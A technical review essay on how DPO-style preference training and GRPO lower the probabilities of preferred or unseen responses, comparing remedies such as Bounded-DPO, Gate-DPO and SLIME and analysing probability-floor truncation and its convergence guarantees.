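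Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this effect on Pythia-410M, a small language model, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. DPO lowered the log probability of preferred responses by 11.9 and of dispreferred responses by 26.4, while the log probability of the model's likeliest outputs rose by 5.9. The drop of 11.9 made preferred responses about 150,000 times less likely. The size of the effect varies with the model and the data. On the same dataset, the log probability of preferred responses fell by 6.2 with Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B. On the UltraFeedback dataset, preferred responses became more likely with LLaMA-7B.

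### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some responses. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy samples a group of responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the squeezing effect limits exploration here too.

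Huo and colleagues mainly use Pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of 128 sampled answers is correct, as a practical proxy for response coverage. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on three amounts of data and tested them on five sets of olympiad problems. For the 1.5B model, GRPO lowered Pass@128 in 11 of the 15 comparisons with the untrained model, as squeezing would predict. For the 7B model, it raised Pass@128 in all 15. They suggest that the smaller model starts with a more concentrated distribution, but they did not test this.

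Their more direct evidence is weak. They checked whether the responses produced by always choosing the most likely token had become more probable. On one set of problems, GRPO raised the average log probability of these responses from −124.3 to −122.4, but a rise would also be expected if the model had simply learned more correct answers. On the other set, the reported values for GRPO, SPS and a third method agree to seven decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Responses sampled after GRPO were also no more alike than the original model's, with similarity scores of 88.2 and 88.3. The paper's proof changes only the logit of the penalised response, as in the middle column of the table above, and contains a sign error. Its own formula makes every other response more likely.

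The proposed remedy, Steering Probability Squeezing (SPS), alternates GRPO with a short phase of training on the model's own samples, favouring those to which the model assigns low probability. This phase, which the authors call inverse reinforcement learning, is in practice close to ordinary supervised training on those samples. SPS had a higher Pass@128 than GRPO in 16 of 30 comparisons, the same in 8 and a lower one in 6. All six lower scores were with the 7B model, where the two methods were even. Each test set has about 30 problems, so one extra solved problem raises the score by about 3.3 points.

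The results show that GRPO can reduce the range of problems a small model solves, but they do not show that squeezing is the cause.

### Does DPO's gradient explode?

Cho and colleagues give another reason to limit the influence of dispreferred responses. The size of the DPO loss's derivative with respect to the probability of y⁻ is

βσ(−βm) / π(y⁻),

which grows without limit as π(y⁻) goes to zero. They conclude that DPO's updates become unbounded.

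The formula is correct, but training changes the probabilities only through the weights, which change the logits. The derivative of π(y⁻) with respect to any logit contains a factor π(y⁻), which cancels the formula's denominator. With respect to the logits of whole responses, the gradient is βσ(−βm) for y⁻, −βσ(−βm) for y⁺, and zero for all other responses. The coefficient βσ(−βm) is always less than β, and Mouiche and Bahi write the gradient with the same coefficient.

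In the example with both responses starting at 0.20 and β = 0.1, hold y⁺ fixed while y⁻ becomes rarer:

| Probability of y⁻ | Derivative with respect to the probability | Derivative with respect to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.0001 | 319 | 0.032 |
| 0.0000000001 | about 100 million | 0.011 |

The same bound applies to each token's logits, so the total can grow with the length of the response. The gradient with respect to the weights also depends on the network. DPO training may well be unstable for those reasons, but not because of division by a tiny probability.

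The last column shows a different problem. When y⁻ is two billion times less likely than at the start, the loss still pushes it down with a fifth of the original strength. Making y⁻ even less likely gains little, but the side effects on similar responses continue.

### Limiting what the dispreferred response can contribute

Bounded-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the policy's probability of y⁻ in the loss with a mixture:

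π_mix(y⁻) = λπ(y⁻) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻), with λ between 0 and 1.

The loss becomes −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π_mix(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]). The mixture exists only inside the loss, and the model still samples from π. (Some preference games also use mixtures with a reference policy, but as opponents.)

Since π_mix(y⁻) cannot fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻), lowering y⁻ can add at most log(1/(1 − λ)) to the margin, or 0.69 when λ = 0.5. Any further improvement has to come from y⁺. The push against y⁻ fades accordingly. Compared with DPO at the same margin, Bounded-DPO multiplies it by

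λπ(y⁻) / π_mix(y⁻).

With λ = 0.5, this factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.09 once y⁻ is ten times less likely than under the reference, and 0.01 once it is a hundred times less likely. This decrease is the useful part of the method, whether or not DPO's gradient explodes.

Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5B Qwen model with DPO and with Bounded-DPO for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Both methods made the rejected response y⁻ less likely, but DPO also made the preferred response y⁺ less likely, while Bounded-DPO made it more likely. The final KL divergence from the reference policy was 372 for DPO and 177 for Bounded-DPO.

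The researchers then trained on the full dataset and tested instruction following on the IFEval benchmark. Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 against DPO's 25.3 with a 0.5B model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7B model. On school mathematics problems, the 0.5B model scored 30.0 with Bounded-DPO and 27.5 with DPO. Bounded-DPO scored higher in all three comparisons, but the gains are small. They ran each configuration only once, and IFEval has 541 prompts, so an accuracy of 20% has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

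### Weakening the push on rare responses

Bounded-DPO weakens the push when y⁻ is rare compared with the reference policy. Gate-DPO, from Mouiche and Bahi, does so when y⁻ is rare in absolute terms. It computes s, the geometric mean of the token probabilities in y⁻, and from it a gate

g = σ(α(s − τ)).

The loss is −log σ(β[r⁺ − g r⁻]), where g is a gate and r⁺ and r⁻ are the log-ratios of the policy's probability to the reference policy's probability for the preferred and dispreferred responses. Training treats g as a constant when computing the gradient, so it cannot reduce the loss by changing the gate.

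With the default values α = 50 and τ = 0.1, the gate is 0.99 when the mean token probability is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. Its minimum is 0.007. A second version replaces the mean with the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and sets τ = 0.005. Its gate never falls below 0.44, so it removes at most 56% of the push.

The gate also keeps a useful gradient on y⁺ for longer, because a fall in the probability of y⁻ adds less to the margin and the loss takes longer to flatten out.

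Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M. The table gives changes in log units from the fine-tuned starting model:

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

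The column for unrelated responses matters most for collapse, because a response that appears in no pair could still be the best one. DPO left these responses much less likely than the preferred ones, and Gate-DPO largely prevented this. Much of the improvement doesn't require a gate, since Cal-DPO, which steers the log-ratios towards fixed targets, did almost as well.

DPO-Shift also weakens the push on y⁻, but it multiplies the dispreferred term by the same factor for every pair, regardless of how rare the response is. It barely helped in this comparison. That result covers only one small model and one schedule for the factor, so it is weak evidence about other settings. Ren and Sutherland's own remedy, extending the supervised fine-tuning before DPO, did not help preferred responses here either, and they fell by 12.2.

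Gate-DPO raised the probability of preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. It is less clear whether this leads to better answers. Two language models acting as judges favoured the gated versions in 52% to 69% of cases, depending on the comparison, but they judged responses to only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi did not report results on standard benchmarks.

### Penalising low probabilities directly

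DPO-Positive adds a penalty when y⁺ becomes rarer than under the reference policy. As Cho and colleagues present it, the loss is

−log σ(β × [m − k × max(0, log(π_ref(y⁺)/π(y⁺)))]),

where k sets the strength of the penalty. They used k = 5, following the method's original authors. The penalty makes displacement costlier but does not rule it out. If y⁺ has halved, the loss is above its starting value until y⁻ has fallen to 1/64 of its reference probability. Beyond that point, it is below its starting value even though y⁺ is rarer. In general, the threshold for y⁻ is the factor by which y⁺ has fallen, raised to the power k + 1.

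In the small-scale run described above, DPO-Positive raised the probability of y⁺. It scored higher than DPO on IFEval with the 0.5B model (26.5 against 25.3) but slightly lower with the 7B model (72.5 against 72.7).

A simpler option is to add −α log π(y⁺) to the DPO loss, which amounts to supervised training on preferred responses. Cho and colleagues object that this term can outweigh the DPO loss. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, its gradient with respect to log π(y⁺) is always at least ten times as large as DPO's. In their small-scale run with the term added, the KL divergence reached 347, almost as high as with DPO alone.

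SLIME, which Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, propose, includes a supervised term of this kind with a weight of 0.1. It uses no reference policy. A margin term raises y⁺ relative to y⁻ until the difference in average log probability per token reaches 1.5, and then switches off. At that point a typical token in y⁺ is about 4.5 times as likely as one in y⁻. The third term penalises rare tokens in y⁻:

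0.1 × the average over tokens of softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5,

where p is the token's probability and softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u)), a smooth version of max(0, u). A token contributes 0.01 to this average if its probability is 0.5, 0.2 at 0.1, 2.1 at 0.01 and 7.6 at 0.001.

The penalty opposes the margin term. With the default settings, its derivative with respect to a token's log probability is larger in magnitude than the margin term's when the token's probability is below about 0.015, so the loss raises the probability of such tokens in y⁻. This acts as a soft floor, though updates for other examples can still push a token's probability below it.

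Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. SLIME scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, a conversation test, with all three: 5.49 against 4.92 for Llama3.2-3B, 5.93 against 5.30 for Qwen3-4B, and 6.15 against 5.15 for Gemma3-4B. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, DPO did better with Llama3.2-3B (11.1 against 9.7) and SLIME with the other two, by margins close to the reported uncertainty.

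Removing SLIME's supervised term cut Gemma3-4B's MT-Bench score to 5.21, and removing its penalty on rare tokens cut it to 5.74, so the supervised term seems to matter more than the penalty. But changing the exponent from 2.5 to other values between 1 and 3 gave scores from 5.66 to 5.86 with no clear pattern, so part of these differences may be noise. The paper reports no log probabilities, so it offers no direct evidence that SLIME prevents displacement.

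### A bounded loss and a bounded policy

A limit on what one response contributes to the loss does not automatically limit how far the policy can move. Bounded-DPO does provide such a limit, but only for preferred responses. Cho and colleagues prove that if the dataset has a single pair, training starts at the reference policy and the loss falls at every step, then

π(y⁺) ≥ (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁺).

The margin starts at zero, so as long as the loss is no higher than at the start, the margin is at least zero. This means π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) is at least as large as π_mix(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻), which is never below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, y⁺ therefore keeps at least half of its reference probability, even if the loss rises at some steps.

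With several pairs, the probability of one preferred response can fall further if lower losses on other pairs offset it. For example, suppose there are two pairs, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and each preferred response has a reference probability of 0.4. If the first pair reaches its lowest possible loss, the preferred response in the second can fall to 11% of its reference probability without raising the average loss above its starting value. A weaker bound still applies to the average across pairs. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, an average loss no higher than at the start implies an average margin of at least zero, so the average log probability of preferred responses cannot fall by more than log(1/(1 − λ)). This limits likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it, since they use the same average.

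The supervised term gives a similar guarantee. The DPO part of the loss starts at log 2 and cannot go below zero, so while the total is no higher than at the start, the average log probability of preferred responses can fall by at most (log 2)/α. The table compares the methods under that condition:

| Method | Largest possible fall in the average log probability of preferred responses |
|---|---|
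| DPO | No limit |
| DPO-Positive | No limit |
| DPO-Shift | No limit |
| Gate-DPO | No useful limit |
| DPO with a supervised term, α = 1 | 0.69 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.69 |
| SLIME, default settings | More than 13 per token |

Gate-DPO has no useful limit because its gate depends on probability per token, while the margin depends on the whole response. If the typical token probability in a 200-token response falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the response loses 220 log units, and half of them still count towards the margin. SLIME's limit is too loose to be meaningful because its supervised term has a small weight. If the two responses are equally likely per token, SLIME's margin term alone starts at about 1.4, and dividing that by the weight of 0.1 gives a limit of nearly 14. These are worst cases, and Gate-DPO's measured results were far better than its guarantee.

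None of these losses sets a lower limit on the probability of a response outside the dataset. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the Bounded-DPO loss is lowest when y⁺ has probability 1 and every other response has probability 0. If y⁺ is good but the best response appears in no pair, the policy that minimises the loss never produces the best response. Protecting it would require a lower limit on the probability that the policy itself assigns to every response, labelled or not.

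## How does truncation against a reference policy work?

Truncation sets a lower limit on each action's probability, equal to a chosen fraction of its probability under a reference policy. After each gradient update, it raises any probability below its limit to that limit and takes the added probability from a single high-probability action. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that if the fraction is small enough, this adjustment never lowers the KL-regularised objective, whatever the rewards are.

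They define truncation for a tabular softmax policy on a single prompt, with a finite list of actions. So far it is mainly a tool for proving convergence. Nash Prox, the algorithm they run on language models, uses ordinary gradient steps without truncation.

### The algorithm

Choose a reference policy ν that gives every action a positive probability, and a threshold τ between 0 and 1. Suppose that a gradient update has just produced the policy π. Truncation then works as follows:

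1. Compute each action's probability ratio, r(y) = π(y)/ν(y).
2. Find the low actions, whose ratio is below τ. If there are none, keep π unchanged.
3. Raise each low action to probability τν(y), and let δ be the total probability added.
4. Subtract δ from the action with the largest ratio, the donor. Leave all other actions alone.
5. Add log(new probability/old probability) to each action's logit.

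The last step changes only the logits of the donor and the low actions. Setting each action's logit to the log of its new probability gives the same policy, because the two sets of logits differ by a constant.

Suppose that ν is uniform over three actions and τ = 0.05, so the floor is 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. Training has pushed the third action far below it:

| Action | Probability before | Ratio before | Ratio after | Probability after | Change in logit |
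|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (donor) | 0.9000 | 2.7 | 2.65 | 0.8834 | −0.019 |
| Second | 0.0999 | 0.2997 | 0.2997 | 0.0999 | 0 |
| Third | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.0167 | +5.116 |

The third action gains 0.0166 and the donor loses the same amount. If the third action is the only optimal response, the response coverage falls from 10,000 to 60, so a batch of 64 samples will probably contain it. Its exact gradient, which is proportional to its probability, also becomes more than 150 times larger unless its reward is very close to the average. But truncation doesn't use rewards, so it would have raised the third action just as much if that action had been the worst of the three.

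### When the result is a valid policy

The new probabilities always sum to one, because the donor loses exactly what the low actions gain. But if the donor's probability were less than δ, it would become negative, and the result would not be a policy. Suppose ν is uniform over ten actions, τ is 0.9, and π splits its probability almost evenly between two actions. The other eight would need about 0.72 in total, but the donor has only about 0.5.

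Tiapkin and colleagues rule this out by requiring

τ ≤ ν_min/(1 + ν_min),

where ν_min is the smallest probability under ν. For K equally likely actions, the limit is 1/(K + 1), which is 0.25 for three actions and 0.09 for ten.

This condition keeps the donor's ratio at 1 or above. Let N be the total probability of the low actions under ν. The ν-weighted average of all ratios is 1, and the low actions have ratios below τ, so the largest ratio, which is the donor's, must be at least 1 + N(1 − τ). Raising the low actions' ratios to τ takes at most τN of probability from the donor, which lowers its ratio by at most τN/ν_min. Under the condition, this drop is at most N(1 − τ), so the donor's ratio stays at or above 1.

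The donor therefore keeps at least its reference probability, and every action ends at or above the floor, so applying the truncation again would change nothing. The condition must cover every possible policy, so it's often stricter than necessary for a particular policy. In the three-action example, the donor could have given up much more probability.

### Why truncation does not lower the regularised objective

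Consider first the simplest case, in which rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty uses the same reference policy ν as the floor. The objective is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ ν).

Moving probability δ away from the donor can reduce the average reward by at most δ. The reduction is exactly δ when the donor has reward 1 and all the low actions have reward 0.

The adjustment also lowers the KL divergence. Moving a very small amount of probability ε from an action with ratio R to one with ratio r lowers the divergence by ε log(R/r). Throughout the adjustment, the donor's ratio stays at 1 or above and each low action's ratio stays at τ or below, so each unit of probability moved lowers the divergence by at least log(1/τ).

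Together, the two effects change the objective by at least

δ × (β log(1/τ) − 1).

This is zero or more whenever

τ ≤ exp(−1/β).

If the rewards spanned a range of width W instead of 1, the limit would be exp(−W/β).

In the example, the KL divergence falls from 0.773 to 0.691, a drop of 0.082. The argument guarantees a drop of at least 0.0166 × log 20, or about 0.050. The actual drop is larger because the third action starts far below the floor and the donor's ratio is well above 1.

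At β = 0.5, the lower penalty adds 0.041 to the objective, while the average reward can fall by at most 0.0166, so the objective rises by at least 0.024. At β = 0.1, the lower penalty adds only 0.0082. If the donor has reward 1 and the third action has reward 0, the objective then falls by 0.0084. For this policy, the objective is certain to rise only when β is above about 0.20. The general condition is stricter and requires β to be at least 0.33 when τ = 0.05.

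Tiapkin and colleagues prove the result for a preference game, where an action's reward is the probability that it beats the opponent's response. That probability also lies between 0 and 1, so the same bound applies against every opponent. The truncated policy's worst result under the regularised objective is therefore at least as good as the original policy's.

The guarantee does not cover raw reward. If the donor has reward 1 and the third action has reward 0, the average reward falls by 0.0166 at any β. A larger β only increases the weight on the KL divergence in the objective. If the third action is the best, with reward 1, and the donor has reward 0.9, the average reward rises immediately, but only by 0.0017. The main benefit would come later, because training can now find and reinforce the best action.

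### How β limits the floor

The exponential condition makes the guaranteed floor very low when β is small. For three equally likely reference actions, the largest admissible values are:

| β | Largest τ | Floor on each probability | Average draws to see an action at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.045 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.0022 | 445 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.000015 | 66,000 |
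| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000000007 | 1.5 billion |

In the first row, the limit comes from the condition that protects the donor, because exp(−1) would be 0.37. In all the other rows, it comes from exp(−1/β).

At β = 0.1, the third action's probability of 0.0001 is already above the guaranteed floor, so an admissible truncation would not change the example policy, and the response coverage could remain at 10,000. A trainer could still choose τ = 0.05, but that truncation might lower the regularised objective.

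A better proof could not remove the exponential. If the three rewards are 1, 0 and 0 and β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the regularised objective gives each bad action a probability of 0.000045. A higher floor would change that policy and lower the objective, because the policy is the only optimum. The guaranteed floor of 0.000015 is within a factor of three of this limit.

The limit on τ also ensures that truncation never excludes the optimal policy. The formula for the optimal KL-regularised policy implies that each action's probability is at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. Truncation extends this minimum to the policies reached during training.

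### When the floor and the penalty use different reference policies

Tiapkin and colleagues allow the floor to use one reference policy, ν, and the KL penalty another, π_ref. A move that brings the policy closer to ν can take it further from π_ref, so the threshold has to be lower. Let G be the gap between the largest and smallest values of log(ν(y)/π_ref(y)). Their full condition is

τ ≤ min(exp(−1/β − G), ν_min/(1 + ν_min)).

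(They write the gap as twice a seminorm and call the penalty weight λ.) If ν equals π_ref, G is zero and the condition reduces to the simpler one.

A uniform ν might seem the safest choice because it protects every action equally. But suppose that π_ref gives three actions probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Then exp(−G) is 1/98, and the best choice of ν depends on β:

| β | Floor for the rare actions, ν uniform | Floor for the rare actions, ν = π_ref |
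|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00046 | 0.000099 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000015 | 0.00000045 |

At β = 0.5, using π_ref for the floor gives the lower result because the condition that protects the donor sets the limit and ν_min is only 0.01. At β = 0.1, the exponential condition sets the limit for both choices. In that case, using π_ref gives every action at least as high a floor as any other ν would.

The separate reference policies matter because one of the algorithms Tiapkin and colleagues analyse adds a temporary KL penalty towards a recent version of the trained policy. Within each round, the two penalties act like one heavier penalty towards a blend of the original reference and the recent policy. In their contextual bandit experiment, the temporary weight is ten times β, so the combined weight is 11β. With β = 0.1, the exponential limit on τ would rise from 0.000045 to 0.40 if ν were this blend. However,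 the guarantee then applies to the temporary objective. The floor is also a fraction of the blend's probabilities, so an action that is rare in the blend still gets a low floor.

### How the method developed

Tiapkin and colleagues compare their truncation argument to earlier ones by Zhang and colleagues (2021) and Labbi and colleagues (cited in a 2025 version). Zhang and colleagues combined a softmax policy with log-barrier regularisation, which penalises very low probabilities much more heavily than a KL penalty towards the reference does. They obtained convergence rates that depend polynomially on the properties of the problem, but their guarantee does not cover the final policy.

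*On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) is the published version of the later work. In federated training, several agents learn in their own environments and a central server averages their parameters. The server truncates the policy after each round of averaging, applying the same minimum probability to every action in every state, without a separate reference policy. The objective includes an entropy bonus, which equals a KL penalty towards the uniform policy up to a constant.

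Each agent makes a sequence of decisions. With K actions per state, a discount factor γ and an entropy weight β, the paper's threshold is

τ = min((1/3) × exp(−(16 + 8γβ log K)/(β(1 − γ)² ρ_min)), 1/(3⁸ K⁴)).

Here ρ_min is the smallest probability with which training starts in any state.

Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, return to a floor measured against a reference policy. They also consider penalties other than KL divergence. For a KL penalty, their threshold becomes

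τ = min(exp(−(16 + 8γβd)/(β(1 − γ)² ρ_min)), 1/16, p/2),

where p is a lower bound on the reference policy's probabilities and d is the largest KL divergence that any policy can have from the reference.

In *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*, Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026) apply the absolute floor to a method that also learns a critic, a second function that estimates long-run values. They use the same threshold as in the federated paper. The floor lets them bound the noise in the policy's gradient when the critic is exact.

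As printed, two of these algorithms guarantee only half of the stated floor. In both the federated paper and *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, truncation raises an action's probability to the floor only if it is at most half the floor. An action at 70% of the floor is left unchanged, although the theorems state that every action ends at or above the floor. The actor-critic paper avoids this by truncating every action at or below the floor. This factor of two matters little compared with the exponential.

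### How conservative the thresholds are for sequences of decisions

These formulas are very conservative. For a single decision with three actions and β = 0.5, the federated formula gives a floor of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, while the condition from Tiapkin and colleagues allows 0.045. For a sequence of decisions with γ = 0.9 and ρ_min = 0.1, the federated formula gives about 10⁻¹⁷³³³, which is far too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to store.

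Most of this caution seems unnecessary, because the argument for a single decision extends to sequences. Consider using the truncated policy for one step and the old policy afterwards. In any state, moving probability δ costs at most δ times the range of possible long-run values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that range is at most (1 + γβ log K)/(1 − γ), including future entropy bonuses. The immediate entropy bonus rises by at least δβ log(1/τ), where τ is now measured relative to a uniform policy. The one-step change therefore cannot lower the value of any state if

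τ ≤ exp(−(1 + γβ log K)/(β(1 − γ))),

provided that τ is also at most 1/(K + 1). By the standard policy improvement argument, a change that lowers no state's value when used for one step also lowers none when used at every step.

With the same numbers, this condition allows τ to be about 10⁻¹³. The starting distribution no longer matters, and 1 − γ appears to the first power instead of the second. The threshold still shrinks exponentially as β falls, and 10⁻¹³ is far too small to help a trainer who samples a few thousand responses.

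### Other penalties allow a higher floor

The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. As an action's ratio falls towards zero, the benefit of restoring it grows only as log(1/r), so the ratio must be tiny before that benefit outweighs a possible loss of reward. A penalty that rises more steeply near zero allows a higher floor.

In *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, Labbi and colleagues study Tsallis divergences, a family that includes such penalties. One member is

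2 × Σ (√π(y) − √ν(y))².

Here the benefit of restoring a rare action grows as 1/√r. For a single decision, the same argument as before gives the condition

τ ≤ 1/(1 + 1/(2β))²,

together with the limit that protects the donor. The two penalties differ most when β is small:

| β | Exponential limit with the KL penalty | Limit with this Tsallis penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.028 |
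| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00038 |

The Tsallis penalty raises the floor, but it also changes which policy is optimal. At a given β, it can leave much more probability on bad actions than the KL penalty would. Labbi and colleagues also replace softmax with a function that matches the penalty. Their convergence rates depend on this change, but their guarantee that truncation improves the regularised objective applies to any policy, however the model computes its probabilities.

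### Comparison with renormalising and mixing

Simpler methods can also keep probabilities away from zero. One raises every probability below the floor to the floor, then divides all the probabilities by their new sum. Another replaces π with the mixture (1 − τ)π + τν. The table applies each method to the example, again with τ = 0.05. When β is above the value in the last column, this policy's regularised objective must rise for any rewards between 0 and 1.

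| Method | First | Second | Third | Probability moved | Fall in KL | Smallest β for a certain gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.8834 | 0.0999 | 0.0167 | 0.0166 | 0.082 | 0.20 |
| Clip and renormalise | 0.8853 | 0.0983 | 0.0164 | 0.0163 | 0.077 | 0.21 |
| Mix with ν | 0.8717 | 0.1116 | 0.0168 | 0.0283 | 0.107 | 0.26 |

Clipping and renormalising gives almost the same policy, but the third action ends slightly below the floor because renormalising lowers every probability. The shortfall is always less than τ/(1 + τ) of the floor, or about 5% here. Renormalising can also push an action that was just above the floor below it. Truncation avoids both problems by removing probability only from the action with the largest ratio, where removing a small amount also lowers the KL divergence the most.

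Taking all the probability needed to raise other actions from one donor action keeps the floors very low when there are many actions. If ν is uniform over 1,000 actions, the condition that protects the donor limits τ to about 0.001, so no floor can exceed one in a million, however large β is. Renormalising spreads the reduction over many actions and remains valid with a larger τ.

Mixing always brings every action's probability to at least the floor and gives a valid policy for any τ between 0 and 1. But it changes every policy except ν itself, even when no action's probability is low. If training has already found the best regularised policy, mixing makes it worse, whereas truncation with an admissible τ leaves it unchanged. The changes also accumulate. If a trainer replaced 5% of the policy with ν after every update, and the updates changed nothing, about half of the original policy would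 be gone after 14 rounds.

A standard projection would instead replace the logits with the nearest set that satisfies the floor. Tiapkin and colleagues warn that this could undo progress, because the objective is not a convex function of the logits and the nearest allowed point may have a lower value.

Mixing has a practical advantage over truncation because a program can sample from the mixture without calculating the probability of every action. It draws from ν with probability τ and from π otherwise. Truncation requires finding all the low actions and the action with the largest ratio, which is easy for three actions but impractical when each action is a whole response.

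## What convergence guarantees does a probability floor make possible?

With a probability floor, each exact gradient step on a KL-regularised objective provably closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the best value. Without a floor, that fraction depends on the current policy and can approach zero as an action becomes rare. The main weakness of these guarantees is that the fixed fraction can be exponentially small in 1/β.

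### How a floor makes the constant uniform

Consider a tabular softmax policy on a single prompt, with rewards between 0 and 1. Write

q(a) = r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

for an action's reward after the KL penalty. The policy's average of q, written q̄, is the regularised objective J itself. The gradient for each logit is π(a)(q(a) − q̄), and at the optimum every action has the same q.

The shortfall D from the best value has an exact formula:

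D = β log Σ π(a) exp((q(a) − q̄)/β).

Let S be the sum of (q(a) − q̄)² over all actions. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, gives D ≤ S/(2β). If every action has probability at least p_min, the squared length of the gradient is at least p_min² S. Together these give

‖∇J‖² ≥ 2β p_min² D.

This is a Łojasiewicz inequality with the shortfall to the first power, often called a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Its constant still vanishes if p_min does. Truncation with threshold τ and reference policy ν prevents this, because it keeps every probability at or above τν_min. The constant m = βτ²ν_min² then works for every policy that truncation can produce:

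‖∇J‖² ≥ 2mD.

The rate follows in two steps. If L limits how sharply J can curve, a gradient step of size 1/L raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L), which is at least (m/L)D. Truncating afterwards cannot lower J, so after t steps

D_t ≤ (1 − m/L)^t D_0.

Each halving of the shortfall therefore takes at most a fixed number of steps. Under the 1/t rate for unregularised training, each halving can take twice as long as the one before.

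For three equally likely reference actions, the formula for L from Tiapkin and colleagues gives about 2.5 + 7.8β. The table combines it with the largest floors that truncation allows:

| β | Floor on each probability | m | Steps that guarantee a 100-fold smaller shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.0069 | 6,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.0010 | 29,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.0022 | 0.0000010 | 19 million |
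| 0.1 | 0.000015 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 660 billion |
| 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6 × 10²⁰ |

Training can converge far faster than the bound guarantees. At β = 0.1, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and a uniform start, exact gradient ascent with the same step size needs about 300 steps. If it instead starts with the best action at the floor and nearly all the probability on a runner-up with reward 0.9, it needs roughly 100,000 steps. The bound is still several million times larger, because its proof assumes the smallest possible gradient at every step. But 100,000 exact steps is a long time for a problem with three actions, so a floor this low would not let a practical training run recover in a reasonable time.

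### Floors that do not need truncation

With exact gradients and fixed rewards, the KL penalty produces a floor without any truncation. A step of size α changes q(a) by −αβπ(a)(q(a) − q̄), apart from a shift that is the same for every action. If αβ is at most 1, this change moves each q(a) towards the average without overshooting it, so the gap between the largest and smallest q never widens. If training starts at the reference policy, q initially equals r and the gap is at most 1. Since β log(π/π_ref) = r − q, the log-ratios of any two actions differ by at most 2/β. At least one action always has a ratio π/π_ref of 1 or more, so every action keeps at least exp(−2/β) of its reference probability.

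Truncation raises the guaranteed fraction to exp(−1/β), as long as the condition that protects the donor allows it. At β = 0.1, this is an increase from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Because m contains the square of the floor, the guaranteed number of steps falls by a factor of almost 500 million.

The argument without truncation fails when training uses sampled actions. A sampled update does not multiply an action's logit change by that action's probability, so a run of unlucky samples can push that probability below exp(−2/β). *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi et al.) describes its guarantees, which rely on truncation, as the first of their kind to avoid both exponentially large batches and preconditioning (rescaling the gradient, as natural policy gradient does).

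For non-tabular policies, researchers often assume Fisher non-degeneracy. This means that every direction in parameter space always keeps some minimum effect on the policy's log probabilities, as measured by the Fisher information matrix. A nearly deterministic softmax policy violates this assumption because small parameter changes barely affect the actions it samples. The assumption therefore excludes collapse without providing a way to prevent it. Tiapkin and colleagues make this assumption for their results on general parameterisations.

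### Self-play policy gradient

When a policy plays a preference game against itself, each action's reward changes whenever the policy does. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse the simplest algorithm for this setting, self-play policy gradient.

For each prompt, the policy samples two responses, y and y′, and a judge picks the winner. Let p be 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, and let

h = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

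The update clips p − 1/2 − βh to a fixed interval, then multiplies the gradient of log π(y) − log π(y′) by the result. For a tabular policy, this raises one response's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount. The algorithm then truncates the policy.

At β = 0.1, a win for y gives a multiplier of 0.5 when h = 0, 0.2 when h = 3 and zero when h = 5. If h is above 5, the penalty outweighs the win, so y falls relative to y′.

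Apart from truncation and clipping, this is the same algorithm as Online IPO, the online form of the fixed-margin loss IPO. Online IPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))² when y wins and (h + 1/(2β))² when y loses, treating the sampled pair as fixed. Differentiating either loss gives the update above, up to a constant factor. (The paper prints the target as p/(2β), which agrees with this only if a loss counts as −1 instead of 0.) Calandriello and colleagues had already shown that the two methods have the same average gradient, and Tiapkin and colleagues show that their updates also agree on each sample.

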